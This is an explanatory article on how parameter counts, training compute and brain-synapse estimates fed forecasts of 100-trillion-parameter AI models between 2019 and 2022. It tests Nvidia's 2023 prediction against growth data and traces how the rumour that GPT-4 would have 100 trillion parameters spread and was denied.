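# Forecasts of trillion- and hundred-trillion-parameter AI models, and how they fared

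## What is a parameter, and why compare parameters with synapses?

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through many multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Between 2019 and 2022, AI laboratories, chip makers and commentators predicted that models would soon reach about 100 trillion parameters, a common estimate for the number of synapses, or connections between nerve cells, in a human brain. The best-known predictions were a forecast by the chip maker Nvidia that such models would exist by 2023 and a rumour that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 would be one. Both compared a parameter count, which a developer knows exactly, with a synapse count, which neuroscientists can only estimate.

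### A network with nine parameters

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, measure size as the number of free parameters that a developer has to fit to data. A very small network shows what that means. Suppose it takes in two numbers, passes them through two intermediate nodes, A and B, and gives out one number. Each node multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and then adds a constant of its own, the bias. (If the sum at A or B comes out negative, the node passes on zero instead, a fixed rule with no parameter in it.) With inputs of 3 and 2, and some arbitrary starting values for the parameters, the arithmetic runs:

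- Node A: 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 2 − 1 = 2.5
- Node B: 1 × 3 − 1 × 2 + 0 = 1
- Output: 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 4.5

With six weights and three biases, the network has nine parameters. Suppose the right answer for these inputs is 5. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the output, then shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Raising only the output's weight on node A from 2 to 2.1, for example, lifts the answer to 4.75 and halves the error. After many such steps on many examples, the nine numbers fit the data about as well as nine numbers can. The finished parameters stay the same whatever the inputs, and they are what a developer stores and distributes as "the model".

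A model with "7 billion parameters" holds 7 billion such numbers, according to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* course material. In a typical mid-sized language model, about half of them are in feed-forward layers, which work much like the toy network above. About 38% are in attention layers, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text. Most of the rest form a table that first converts each piece of text into numbers.

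### Tokens, FLOP and the cost of training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long word such as "unscrambling" might be split into three tokens. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

The arithmetic involved is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) defines one FLOP as an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers, which are the computer's version of scientific notation. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed.

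The toy network needs six multiplications and six additions to produce its answer, which is 12 FLOP for six weights, or two per weight. Large networks keep the same ratio, and their biases are too few to matter. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, start from this ratio to estimate what training costs. Producing a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. Working out the corrections then takes about twice as much again, because the program must compute how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the values that pass between layers, and each of those calculations costs about as much as the prediction did. Two FLOP plus four makes six:

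training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10^23 because they used the more precise count of 174.6 billion parameters. Carlsmith puts the speed of a V100, an Nvidia chip that then cost around $10,000, at roughly 10^14 FLOP per second. One V100 running continuously at that speed would have taken about a century to train GPT-3. The rule is approximate because it leaves out the extra arithmetic that attention layers use to compare tokens, which is typically less than a tenth of the total for the models that Brown and colleagues examined.

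Because the rule multiplies parameters by tokens, parameter count alone does not determine training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two models from the laboratory DeepMind that used almost the same amount. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, using 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla has only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, using 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP. These totals match the rule to the last digit, so they were presumably calculated with it and don't test it independently. Researchers use scaling laws, fitted formulas for a model's prediction error, to decide how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens.

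### Dense and sparse models

GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters on every token, while a sparse model uses only some of its parameters on each token. The usual sparse design is the mixture of experts, in which the network contains several alternative blocks, called "experts", and a small component called a router sends each token to one or a few of them.

Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters that every token uses, plus eight experts of 1 billion parameters each, and a router picks one expert per token. The model has 10 billion total parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Its training compute depends on the active count, so training takes about 18 billion FLOP per token, compared with 60 billion for a dense model with the same total. The machine still needs enough memory for all 10 billion parameters.

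With the same amount of computation, a developer can therefore build a sparse model with many more total parameters than a dense one. Villalobos and colleagues make this point about early mixture-of-experts systems and exclude them when plotting size against training compute. Brown and colleagues also made the distinction, describing GPT-3 as ten times larger than any previous "non-sparse" language model. For T5, an earlier Google model whose two-part design uses only half its parameters on a given token, they counted three FLOP per parameter instead of six. A prediction of "100 trillion parameters" is thus incomplete unless it is clear whether the number means total or active parameters. The two are equal in a dense model, but in a sparse one they can differ greatly, and so can the computation implied by each reading.

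### Why the synapse?

The comparison between network connections and synapses is much older than large language models. In the 1940s the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain learns by reinforcing connections between neurons, and John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton later helped turn that idea into a basis for machine learning (*Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, Physics Today, 2024). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote in its announcement of their award, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), that a network's nodes represent neurons and that the connections between them "can be likened to synapses", since training can make them stronger or weaker.

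In simplified terms, when a neuron fires, an electrical pulse travels along its axon, the cell's output fibre, to a synapse, where it can trigger the release of chemicals into a narrow gap. These chemicals drift across and raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron, which fires if its voltage passes a threshold. Carlsmith explains that neuroscientists often summarize the expected size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight, and that this weight changes with the past activity of the two cells. In the toy network, the output's weight on node A corresponds to the synaptic weight. It determines how strongly A's value affects the output, its sign determines whether the effect is up or down, and training changes it.

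In this analogy, neurons correspond to nodes and synapses to parameters. (Biases have no obvious counterpart among synapses, but they barely affect the count.) Someone who wanted a network as large as a brain would therefore aim for as many parameters as the brain has synapses, which outnumber neurons by a factor of a thousand or more. Equal counts would not show whether one parameter does as much as one synapse.

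### How many synapses does a human brain have?

Nobody has counted all the brain's synapses. Each is less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, and they are too small and tightly packed for ordinary light microscopes to separate reliably. They also start to decay soon after death. Researchers have estimated the total either by counting a sample under an electron microscope and scaling up, or by multiplying a neuron count by an assumed average number of synapses per neuron.

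The sampling approach has given the firmest numbers, though only for the neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's folded outer layer, the cerebral cortex. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) describes the method. The researchers took a random hemisphere from each brain, divided its neocortex into four major regions, and estimated each region's volume by laying a grid of points over slices and counting the points that fell on tissue. To estimate synapse density, they used a disector, a pair of thin parallel sections a known distance apart, and counted the synapses that appeared in one section but not the other. This kept large synapses from being counted more often than small ones. They multiplied volume by density to get the total, which averaged 164 trillion for five young men, with a spread between brains of about 17% of that figure.

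Decay could have lowered the result. To check, the team left the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs in mortuary-like conditions for two days. The density fell by 3.9%, too little to distinguish from chance. The human sample was still small, with only five brains, all male.

The figure of 150 trillion comes from the same kind of work. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003) gives it as the approximate number of synapses in the human neocortex. The entry *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, quotes a 2005 article by the neurologist David Drachman, who put the neocortex at 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion synapses in total. Drachman's source was Pakkenberg and colleagues, so his article isn't independent evidence for the figure.

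The figure of 125 trillion is less well supported. It appears in a Stanford press release, Goldman (2010), *New imaging method developed at Stanford reveals stunning details of brain connections*, where the physiologist Stephen Smith says that the human cerebral cortex alone has more than 125 trillion synapses. This number was background, not a result of the study that the release announced. That study used mouse tissue, which Smith's team cut into sections 70 nanometres thick, stained with antibodies that glow in different colours, and photographed. They then combined the photographs into a three-dimensional image in which they could count individual synapses.

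The usual estimate of 100 trillion synapses in the whole brain comes from multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, traces the estimate to the standard neuroscience textbook by Eric Kandel and colleagues, and notes that it implies 1,000 synapses for each of 100 billion neurons. Carlsmith quotes the textbook as saying that an average neuron "forms and receives 1,000 to 10,000 synaptic connections", which for 100 billion neurons gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

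That average is hard to defend for the brain as a whole. Most neurons are small granule cells in the cerebellum with only a few synapses each, while a Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have up to 200,000. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* points out that Wikipedia once gave a total of 700 trillion synapses for the brain, apparently by wrongly applying the neocortical average of 7,000 to all 100 billion neurons. Multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron can also count each synapse twice, since every synapse joins two neurons, so Nowinski halves the product in his own calculations. If the textbook average covers both the connections a neuron makes and those it receives, as its wording suggests, halving would lower the range to between 50 trillion and 500 trillion.

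Sampled counts suggest that 100 trillion synapses is too few for the entire brain if the neocortex alone holds about 150 trillion. AI Impacts suspects that the popular figure comes from cortex counts, on the assumption that the cortex has nearly all the synapses. Its own estimate for the whole brain is 180 trillion to 320 trillion. It scales up from 140 trillion in the cortex, using the neocortex's share of the brain's volume (about 80%) for the low end and its share of the brain's energy use (44%) for the high end. This extrapolation is rough because AI Impacts found no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex, but it does start from synapse counts in sampled tissue. Even for the cortex, the textbook figures AI Impacts cites range from 60 trillion to 240 trillion.

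The choice of estimate changes how far GPT-3, the largest dense language model of 2020, stood from the brain's count:

| Synapses | Part of the brain | Basis | GPT-3's parameters as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | Whole brain | 1,000 per neuron, in the textbook that Nowinski cites | 0.175% |
| More than 125 trillion | Cerebral cortex | Smith's remark in Goldman | Under 0.14% |
| About 150 trillion | Neocortex | Sampled tissue, Pakkenberg and colleagues | 0.12% |
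| 164 trillion | Neocortex | Sampled tissue from five brains | 0.11% |
| 180–320 trillion | Whole brain | Scaled up from the cortex by AI Impacts | 0.05–0.10% |
| 1,000 trillion | Whole brain | 10,000 per neuron, in the textbook that Carlsmith quotes | 0.018% |

The forecasters mostly used 100 trillion, the lowest number in the table. That is about 570 times the size of GPT-3, while the highest number is about 5,700 times its size. The smaller gap looked possible to close because language models had been growing so fast. According to Brown and colleagues, models built on the transformer, the network design GPT-3 uses, grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020, a factor of 1,750 in about two years.

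## Who predicted 100-trillion-parameter models, and from what evidence?

The dated forecasts came from an AI laboratory, a chip maker, and a few commentators and amateur forecasters, and most were made between July 2019 and the end of 2021. Nearly all extrapolated from the recent growth in model size, and few considered what training a model of the predicted size would cost.

### OpenAI's target of 2019

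In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman and co-founder, told the Financial Times that the company was testing an old hypothesis that a neural network "close to the size of the human brain" could become an artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people and eventually surpass them. He put such a network "five orders of magnitude" away. He expected OpenAI to spend the money within five years, aiming to build a "human brain-sized" model. The Irish Times also ran the report, as *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*.

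An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so five of them make 100,000. OpenAI's largest language model at the time, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters:

1.5 billion × 100,000 = 150 trillion

That is also the usual figure for synapses in the neocortex. The match is suggestive, but Brockman named neither GPT-2 nor a synapse count in the report, and "five orders of magnitude" is imprecise. Rounded to the nearest whole order, it could mean anything from about 47 trillion to 470 trillion parameters, a range that includes every synapse estimate given above except the highest.

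The newspaper took the remark to imply a computer 100,000 times more powerful than those of 2019. For a dense model, this agrees with reading the remark as a 100,000-fold increase in parameters only if the amount of training text stays the same. With more text, training would take longer or need an even more powerful computer.

The five-year period was for spending $1 billion. OpenAI did not commit to finishing a model by 2024, though a reader could easily think it had. In the same report, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, doubted the whole approach. He said general intelligence "is not going to be a single box" and that any group with a single view of how cognition works would fail. He disputed that size would bring intelligence, but did not say whether anyone could build a network so large.

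### Prices and dates after GPT-3

GPT-3 appeared on 28 May 2020 and gave commentators a faster growth trend to extrapolate. The cloud-computing company Lambda wrote in its technical overview *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* that the largest language models were growing by a factor of ten or more every year. Its examples were BERT-Large with 355 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion in early 2019, T5 with 11 billion late that year, and GPT-3 with 175 billion. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would grow from GPT-3's size to 100 trillion parameters by March 2023. Nvidia later made that date famous, but anyone could have calculated it from the sizes of published models.

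In *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*, a short video from 2020, the podcaster Lex Fridman estimated the cost of training a brain-sized GPT with 100 trillion parameters. He started from an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 on rented chips, based on Lambda's tests, and assumed that cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters. Since 100 trillion is 571 times GPT-3's 175 billion, the larger model would have cost $2.6 billion in 2020. Fridman then cited an OpenAI paper reporting that training efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown eightfold in four years. Dividing by eight for every four years, he got $325 million in 2024, $40 million in 2028 and $5 million in 2032.

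Both steps are questionable. Scaling cost in proportion to parameters assumes that the 100-trillion-parameter model would be trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, or one token for every 333 parameters. And the OpenAI paper measured the arithmetic needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition. Better designs need less, often because they are smaller, but that does not lower the cost of passing a given amount of text through 100 trillion parameters. Cheaper chips would, and Fridman left those out, so his later prices might have been closer to the truth than his reasoning justified. He did caution that imitating the brain might take a much larger network, and that performance improves with size and compute along a power law, so each further gain requires a larger increase than the last.

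*Moore's Law, but on Spice*, a systems engineer's blog post from February 2021, projected when models would pass 100 trillion parameters. It started from Google's Switch Transformer, a sparse model with 1.6 trillion total parameters released the month before. The post called the recent growth "completely unsustainable" and deliberately assumed slower rates. Models would pass 100 trillion parameters in 2027 if their size doubled every year, or in 2024 if it quadrupled every year.

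The post's own target was 700 trillion parameters, based on 100 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each. The 7,000 figure is the same misapplied neocortical average that AI Impacts found on Wikipedia. The mistake hardly affected the forecast, because at one doubling a year, a target seven times higher arrives only three years later, in 2030. The author acknowledged that being wrong by a factor of ten would add "a few more years". Forecasters who assumed steady exponential growth could therefore use a rough synapse count, but an error in the growth rate would shift every date.

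### Nvidia's forecast for 2023

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the best-known prediction on 12 April 2021, in his keynote at the company's GTC conference. According to Rev's *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12* (2021), he said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months, and that Nvidia expected multi-trillion-parameter models by 2022 and "100 trillion plus parameter models by 2023". He added "a very loose comparison" with the human brain, which he said has roughly 125 trillion synapses. Smith had used the same number in 2010, though for the cerebral cortex alone.

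Huang was announcing Megatron, Nvidia's software for training a giant transformer across many chips, and he told the audience that "lots of DGX SuperPODs will be needed around the world". Nvidia was selling these ready-made computing clusters for $7 million to $60 million each, so it had a clear financial interest in bigger models. Its evidence can still be checked because it published the slides.

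The relevant slide has the heading "100 trillion parameters models by 2023" and shows seven models on an axis that runs from 2018 to 2023:

| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| ELMo | 94 million |
| BERT-Large | 340 million |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | 17.2 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion |

The vertical scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the size by ten and steady exponential growth looks like a straight line. The two ends of the series are enough to recover Huang's growth rate. ELMo's paper dates from February 2018 and GPT-3's from May 2020, about 27 months later:

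- 175 billion ÷ 94 million ≈ 1,860, which is 10.9 doublings
- 27.4 months ÷ 10.9 ≈ 2.5 months per doubling

The result changes if the series stops one model earlier, at Turing-NLG in February 2020:

- 17.2 billion ÷ 94 million ≈ 183, which is 7.5 doublings
- 24 months ÷ 7.5 ≈ 3.2 months per doubling

A single model thus shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. Another comparison in Huang's speech also points to the slower rate. He said models had grown 3,000-fold in three years, from Google's original transformer, with 65 million parameters, to GPT-3. That is 11.6 doublings in 36 months, or one every 3.1 months.

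The last point on the chart was more than ten months old when Huang spoke. If dense models had kept doubling in size every two and a half months, the largest would have had about 3 trillion parameters by then. The largest dense model still had fewer than 200 billion. The Switch Transformer was larger, but it is a sparse model, so it belongs on a different curve, and Nvidia's slide does not include it.

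Huang's dates implied slower growth than the rate he gave. Starting from GPT-3, doubling every two and a half months would produce a 100-trillion-parameter model in April 2022, but he promised only "multi-trillion" models for that year. Reaching 100 trillion in 2023, as he forecast, would require doubling every 3.4 to 4.7 months. He didn't explain how he reached his forecast, so it is hard to tell whether Nvidia had allowed for a slowdown or had simply read a round number off the chart.

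A few sentences after the forecast, Huang said that even with Megatron, a one-trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Selene. Selene, Nvidia's own machine, consisted of four SuperPODs and was then the fifth-fastest supercomputer in the world. A dense model 100 times larger, trained on the same amount of text, needs 100 times as much arithmetic, which would have taken Selene 25 to 33 years. To finish in three to four months, a developer would have needed 100 such machines, or 400 SuperPODs, which would have cost about $24 billion at the top list price.

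Huang's figure for one trillion parameters was sound. NVIDIA's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing* reports that Megatron sustained 502 petaFLOP per second on 3,072 chips. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, three months at that speed could train a trillion-parameter model on about 650 billion tokens, roughly twice as many as GPT-3 had. Better hardware and software could have closed only part of the remaining gap to 100 trillion parameters by 2023. Huang would have needed a 100-fold speed-up in two years, and earlier in the same speech he had cited a 13-fold speed-up in five years on a set of scientific programs.

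The forecast is easier to defend if Huang meant the total parameters of sparse models, which need far less computation than dense models of the same size. He did not say so, and his chart included no mixture-of-experts models. If he did mean sparse models, Nvidia would have been applying a growth rate from dense models to sparse ones.

Others in the chip industry quoted growth rates at least as fast. Linley Gwennap, a processor-market analyst, told a conference in the same month that language models were growing about 40-fold a year, according to the IET's *Smaller chips bigger packages even bigger headaches*. That is a doubling every 2.3 months. He said image-recognition models were doubling each year. Later in 2021, Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning research, said language models were doubling every two months.

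### How firm was the trend?

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues measured the growth rate on a much larger sample, which included models Huang could not have known about. They collected 238 notable systems, 129 of them from 2018 to 2022. To qualify, a system needed more than 1,000 citations, recognized historical importance, a record result on a relevant benchmark, or use in an important product. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of model size against publication date. Sizes doubled every 39.1 months from 1952 to 2018 and every 4.2 months from 2018 to 2022.

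The later line fits poorly. Its R², the share of the variation in (logarithmic) size that the date accounts for, is 0.31. The average size rose fast, and the estimated range for its doubling time is fairly narrow, at 3.5 to 4.3 months. But systems published in the same month differed so widely in size that the line is a poor guide to the size of any single one.

A line fitted by the same method to Nvidia's seven points, using the models' publication dates, fits much more closely, with an R² above 0.95. Much of that comes from selection, since each model on the slide is larger than the one before it and the smaller models published in between are missing. A series of record-setting models still suits Huang's purpose, because he was predicting the size of the largest models, not the average. However, seven points are very few, and the last one strongly affects the slope.

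The last point on that line was exceptional. Villalobos and colleagues find only about four tenfold jumps among the language models in their data, including GPT-3's, and only two came after 2010. Extending a line that ends on such a jump assumes that similar jumps will keep coming at short, regular intervals.

Model sizes among the largest systems after GPT-3 give little support for that assumption. Villalobos and colleagues noticed that few models had between 20 billion and 70 billion parameters, so they also fitted separate trends to the systems below and above that gap. The 102 systems below it doubled in size every 8 months, with an R² of 0.25. The 27 systems above it showed no trend, with an R² of 0.00 and a fitted doubling time of 209 months, with a range so wide that it includes shrinkage. Sizes even seemed to fall among the language models in this group, but the researchers suspected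 that a few early sparse models caused the decline. When they excluded Switch and GShard, another Google mixture-of-experts model, the trend was flat.

They warn that dividing such a small sample by both date and size risks overfitting, or finding a pattern in what may be noise. This applies to both the 8-month figure and the flat line. Still, a forecast of 100 trillion parameters concerns the upper group, and the data for that group showed no growth trend to extrapolate.

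The date for 100 trillion moves a great deal with the choice of rate. From GPT-3, the distance is a factor of 571, or 9.2 doublings:

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | 100 trillion reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Catanzaro, 2021 | December 2021 |
| 2.3 months | Gwennap, 2021 | February 2022 |
| 2.5 months | Huang, 2021 | April 2022 |
| 3.2 months | Nvidia's slide without GPT-3 | November 2022 |
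| 3.6 months | Tenfold a year, Lambda | March 2023 |
| 4.2 months | All systems since 2018, Villalobos and colleagues | August 2023 |
| 8 months | Systems below 20 billion, Villalobos and colleagues | July 2026 |
| 39.1 months | All systems before 2018, Villalobos and colleagues | 2050 |

Changing the doubling time from 2.5 months to 8 delays the date by more than four years, although both rates describe roughly the same period. Even July 2026 is optimistic, because it applies the growth rate of smaller models to GPT-3. Starting the 8-month trend from Turing-NLG, one of those smaller models, moves the 100-trillion date to June 2028. The table has no row for systems above 70 billion parameters because their trend is flat and would never reach 100 trillion.

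### Doubts within the industry

Catanzaro of Nvidia, who gave the fastest rate in the table, also explained why it could not last. He said the arithmetic needed for GPT-3 meant that language modelling was "becoming constrained by economics". He cited an estimate of $12 million for training GPT-3 and thought a single model might soon require more than a billion dollars' worth of computer time. Such a model, he thought, would have to "reinvent an entire company" to be worth the money. If cost rises in proportion to parameters, as Fridman had assumed, a billion dollars buys a model of about 15 trillion parameters, and 100 trillion costs nearly $7 billion. Catanzaro expected these models to create enormous value, but he doubted who would pay for them and how soon.

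In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced a dense model with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion tokens. Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* says that AI advances are "far outpacing Moore's law" (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) and that there is "seemingly no end in sight" to the gains from larger models. It refers to models with "trillions of parameters" when discussing the capacity of supercomputers such as Selene, but it gives no dated forecast.

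The new model also showed how far growth had already slowed. Microsoft said it was three times the size of the largest existing model of its type. Tripling in the 16 months since GPT-3 means doubling about every ten months, which is faster than Moore's law. But at Huang's rate, the largest dense model would by then have had about 17 trillion parameters.

The AI company Hugging Face published the essay *Large Language Models: A New Moore's Law?* on its website a few days after the announcement. The essay accepted that model sizes had been growing tenfold a year, but argued that this growth would lead to diminishing returns, higher costs and more complexity. It estimated that repeating the Megatron-Turing experiment would require close to $100 million of equipment, and argued that very few organizations had a use for the result that would justify even a tenth of that. It recommended smaller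 models adapted to particular tasks. Yet it repeated the rumour that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters as uncritically as the enthusiasts did.

### Bets on the parameter count

Barnett (2020) posed the question *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* on Metaculus, a public forecasting website that combines its users' estimates, in February 2020, three months before GPT-3. The 203 forecasters who responded gave a combined probability of 90%. The question resolved as "Yes" on 28 March 2022, almost four years before the deadline.

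This would be a major success for the trend if the forecasters had meant a successor to GPT-3, but the title specified only a deep learning model. It did not require a dense model or a language model, and it set no standard of performance.

In January 2023, Metaculus posted a stricter question with the same deadline. *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) stood at 28% when 35 people had answered, and at 15% by late 2025. Even 15% seems high with so little time left, and may mean that many participants had stopped updating their answers. The gap between the earlier question's 90% and this one's 28% roughly measures how much the word "dense" mattered, though nearly three years of news also separated the two questions.

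A third question, Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained before 2030 have?* (2020), opened on 4 June 2020, a week after GPT-3 appeared. In 2025, its estimate was about 1,000 trillion, ten times the popular synapse count, with a range from 190 trillion to 7,000 trillion. This question also covers machine learning models of every kind, so the answer may not reflect the size of language models.

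The question *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists by the end of 2025?* posed the same difficulty for users of Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money. One user called it "way too ambiguous" and asked whether a model would count if somebody made it by merging 1,400 copies of Llama 2, an openly available language model, into a mixture of experts that used two copies at a time, and then training the result a little further. The reply was yes, if the total came to 100 trillion parameters.

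## Where did the claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters come from?

The rumour that Hugging Face repeated in October 2021 had come from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip maker Cerebras Systems, about two months earlier. Nvidia had extrapolated a trend, but Feldman said he got his number from OpenAI, which made it sound like inside information.

### A remark in Wired

In August 2021 Cerebras announced a cluster of chips that it said could run a network with 120 trillion connections. Knight (2021) covered the announcement for Wired in *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. Feldman, of Cerebras, told him, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and added that it "won't be ready for several years". Knight wrote that Cerebras had spoken with engineers at OpenAI, but he didn't name them or quote them on the figure. The claim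 was therefore second-hand, and it came from a company that had just built a machine for models of about that size.

Knight also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and an investor in Cerebras. Asked whether a GPT 100 times larger would necessarily be smarter, Altman said it was hard to be sure but that he was "optimistic". A hundred times GPT-3 is 17.5 trillion parameters, well short of Feldman's number. Nothing in the article suggests that Knight asked Altman about 100 trillion, so the lack of a denial does not confirm the figure.

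### How the wording hardened

On 11 September 2021 the technology writer Alberto Romero published an article headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters — 500x the Size of GPT-3". He later reviewed his mistakes in *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, an essay for his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. He had quoted Feldman accurately but made the claim firmer in his own words. He dropped "about", although OpenAI had not yet built GPT-4, and changed "several years" to "a few years". He had no way to check the claim and took it at face value. The article drew about 100,000 views, mostly through Google searches, and Romero believes that it and Wired were at first the only sources for the number.

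Some later versions followed Romero's wording more closely than Feldman's. On OpenAI's user forum, daveshapautomator, in *Rumor: GPT-4 to be 500x larger, available in a few years*, used both the "few years" and the multiple of 500, which does not appear in Knight's article. By January 2023 the uncertainty had disappeared entirely, as in a viral tweet by Simon Høiberg that The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reproduces:

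| Version | Size of GPT-4 | When |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman, August 2021 | "will be about 100 trillion" | "several years" |
| Romero, September 2021 | "Will Have 100 Trillion" | "a few years" |
| Forum thread | "500x larger" | "a few years" |
| Høiberg, January 2023 | "has 100 trillion" | "soon" |

Høiberg's tweet came with an image. The typical chart showed GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4. Romero had seen such charts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they spread much further once the chatbot became famous. Two that he reproduced had 5 million Twitter views between them. People also copied the charts from site to site. In *I just saw this graphic and thought it could be interesting*, Juan_Olano shared one from LinkedIn on a forum for machine-learning students with the comment "Amazing".

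The picture may be older than Feldman's remark. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman joked on Lex Fridman's podcast that he had heard it had 100 trillion parameters. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Fridman replied that the "big purple circle" came from a presentation he had given when GPT-3 appeared, evidently his 2020 video comparing GPT-3 with the human brain. He said he had spoken of "GPT-4" when he should have said "GPT-N", meaning some later version, and that journalists had taken a snapshot out of context.

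Fridman was speaking from memory and did not identify the journalists. If he was right, the large circle originally showed an estimate of the brain's synapses, and people later relabelled it as the size of a product. Feldman's remark would then have made an existing picture seem to be backed by a source inside OpenAI.

### Altman's denials

Altman rejected the number within weeks, at an event that few people heard about. In September 2021, he took questions at an online meetup of about 250 people, most of them from LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI is a major topic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future*, he said that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more computing power. (Training a model of the same size on more text takes more computing power.) He expected most of the improvement to come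 from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning. He also said that a 100-trillion-parameter model was a long way off and that OpenAI was not aiming for that size with GPT-4.

Nobody recorded the event. The Decoder relied on notes that a participant had posted on LessWrong. Altman later had them removed because he wanted the conversation to be more off the record. The note-taker had warned that the notes might not be fully accurate, and another participant complained that they left out Altman's hedges and got some things wrong. The notes also describe GPT-4 as text-only, but the version OpenAI released could take images as input. They are therefore an unreliable source for details, though Altman later confirmed their main point in public.

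In January 2023, an interviewer from the venture-capital newsletter StrictlyVC asked Sam Altman whether a picture comparing GPT-3.5 with what people expected of GPT-4 was accurate. Altman answered "No", according to *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), a machine-made transcript. He called the rumour mill "a ridiculous thing" and said it had been that busy for about six months. Futurism and The Decoder report that he called the 100 trillion figure "complete bullshit". The transcript does not contain that phrase, though speech-recognition software can miss words when people talk over each other.

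At an MIT event in April 2023, Altman talked about model size in general. Meyer (2023) quotes him in Fortune as saying that "we're at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways. VentureBeat reports that he complained of "way too much focus on parameter count" but allowed that the count might still trend upwards. He compared this focus to chip makers' race for higher clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. He had evidently made the same comparison on Fridman's podcast, where he said that most people have no idea how many gigahertz their phone's processor runs at and care only about what the phone can do.

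Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the rival developer Cohere, thought Altman's comments reflected a technical finding from the past year that "we may have made models larger than necessary". But at a later talk at Stanford, Altman said the data clearly supported further scaling, The Decoder reports. That is compatible with his remarks at MIT, since a developer can scale up training data and compute as well as model size.

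### Did Feldman mean a later model?

Romero suggests that Feldman may have been describing a successor to GPT-4. The timing supports this, since Feldman told Wired that GPT-4 was several years away, but OpenAI released it about 19 months later. Altman said on Fridman's podcast that OpenAI had finished the model the previous summer, about a year after Feldman's remark.

OpenAI's Brockman had also talked publicly in 2019 about building a model as large as the human brain, which would be roughly this size. OpenAI's engineers could well have mentioned the same ambition to a chip maker, and Feldman could have used "GPT-4" to mean whatever came after GPT-3, just as Fridman says he did.

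However, Feldman did say "GPT-4", and as an outsider he could easily have been wrong about OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI may also have changed its plans between its talks with Cerebras and the September meetup, where Altman described work on getting more out of smaller models. The most likely explanation is that the figure referred to a later model, because that accounts for both the size and the date without assuming that Feldman invented anything. But the evidence for this is two words of his and a guess about a private conversation.

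### Why did the correction travel more slowly?

In April 2022, Romero published a second article, which reported that GPT-4 would not have 100 trillion parameters. By the time he wrote his essay, that article had about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original. But the charts reached millions of people, usually without citing a source. Romero had assumed that readers would trace the number back to his first article and find the disclaimer he had added, but few did.

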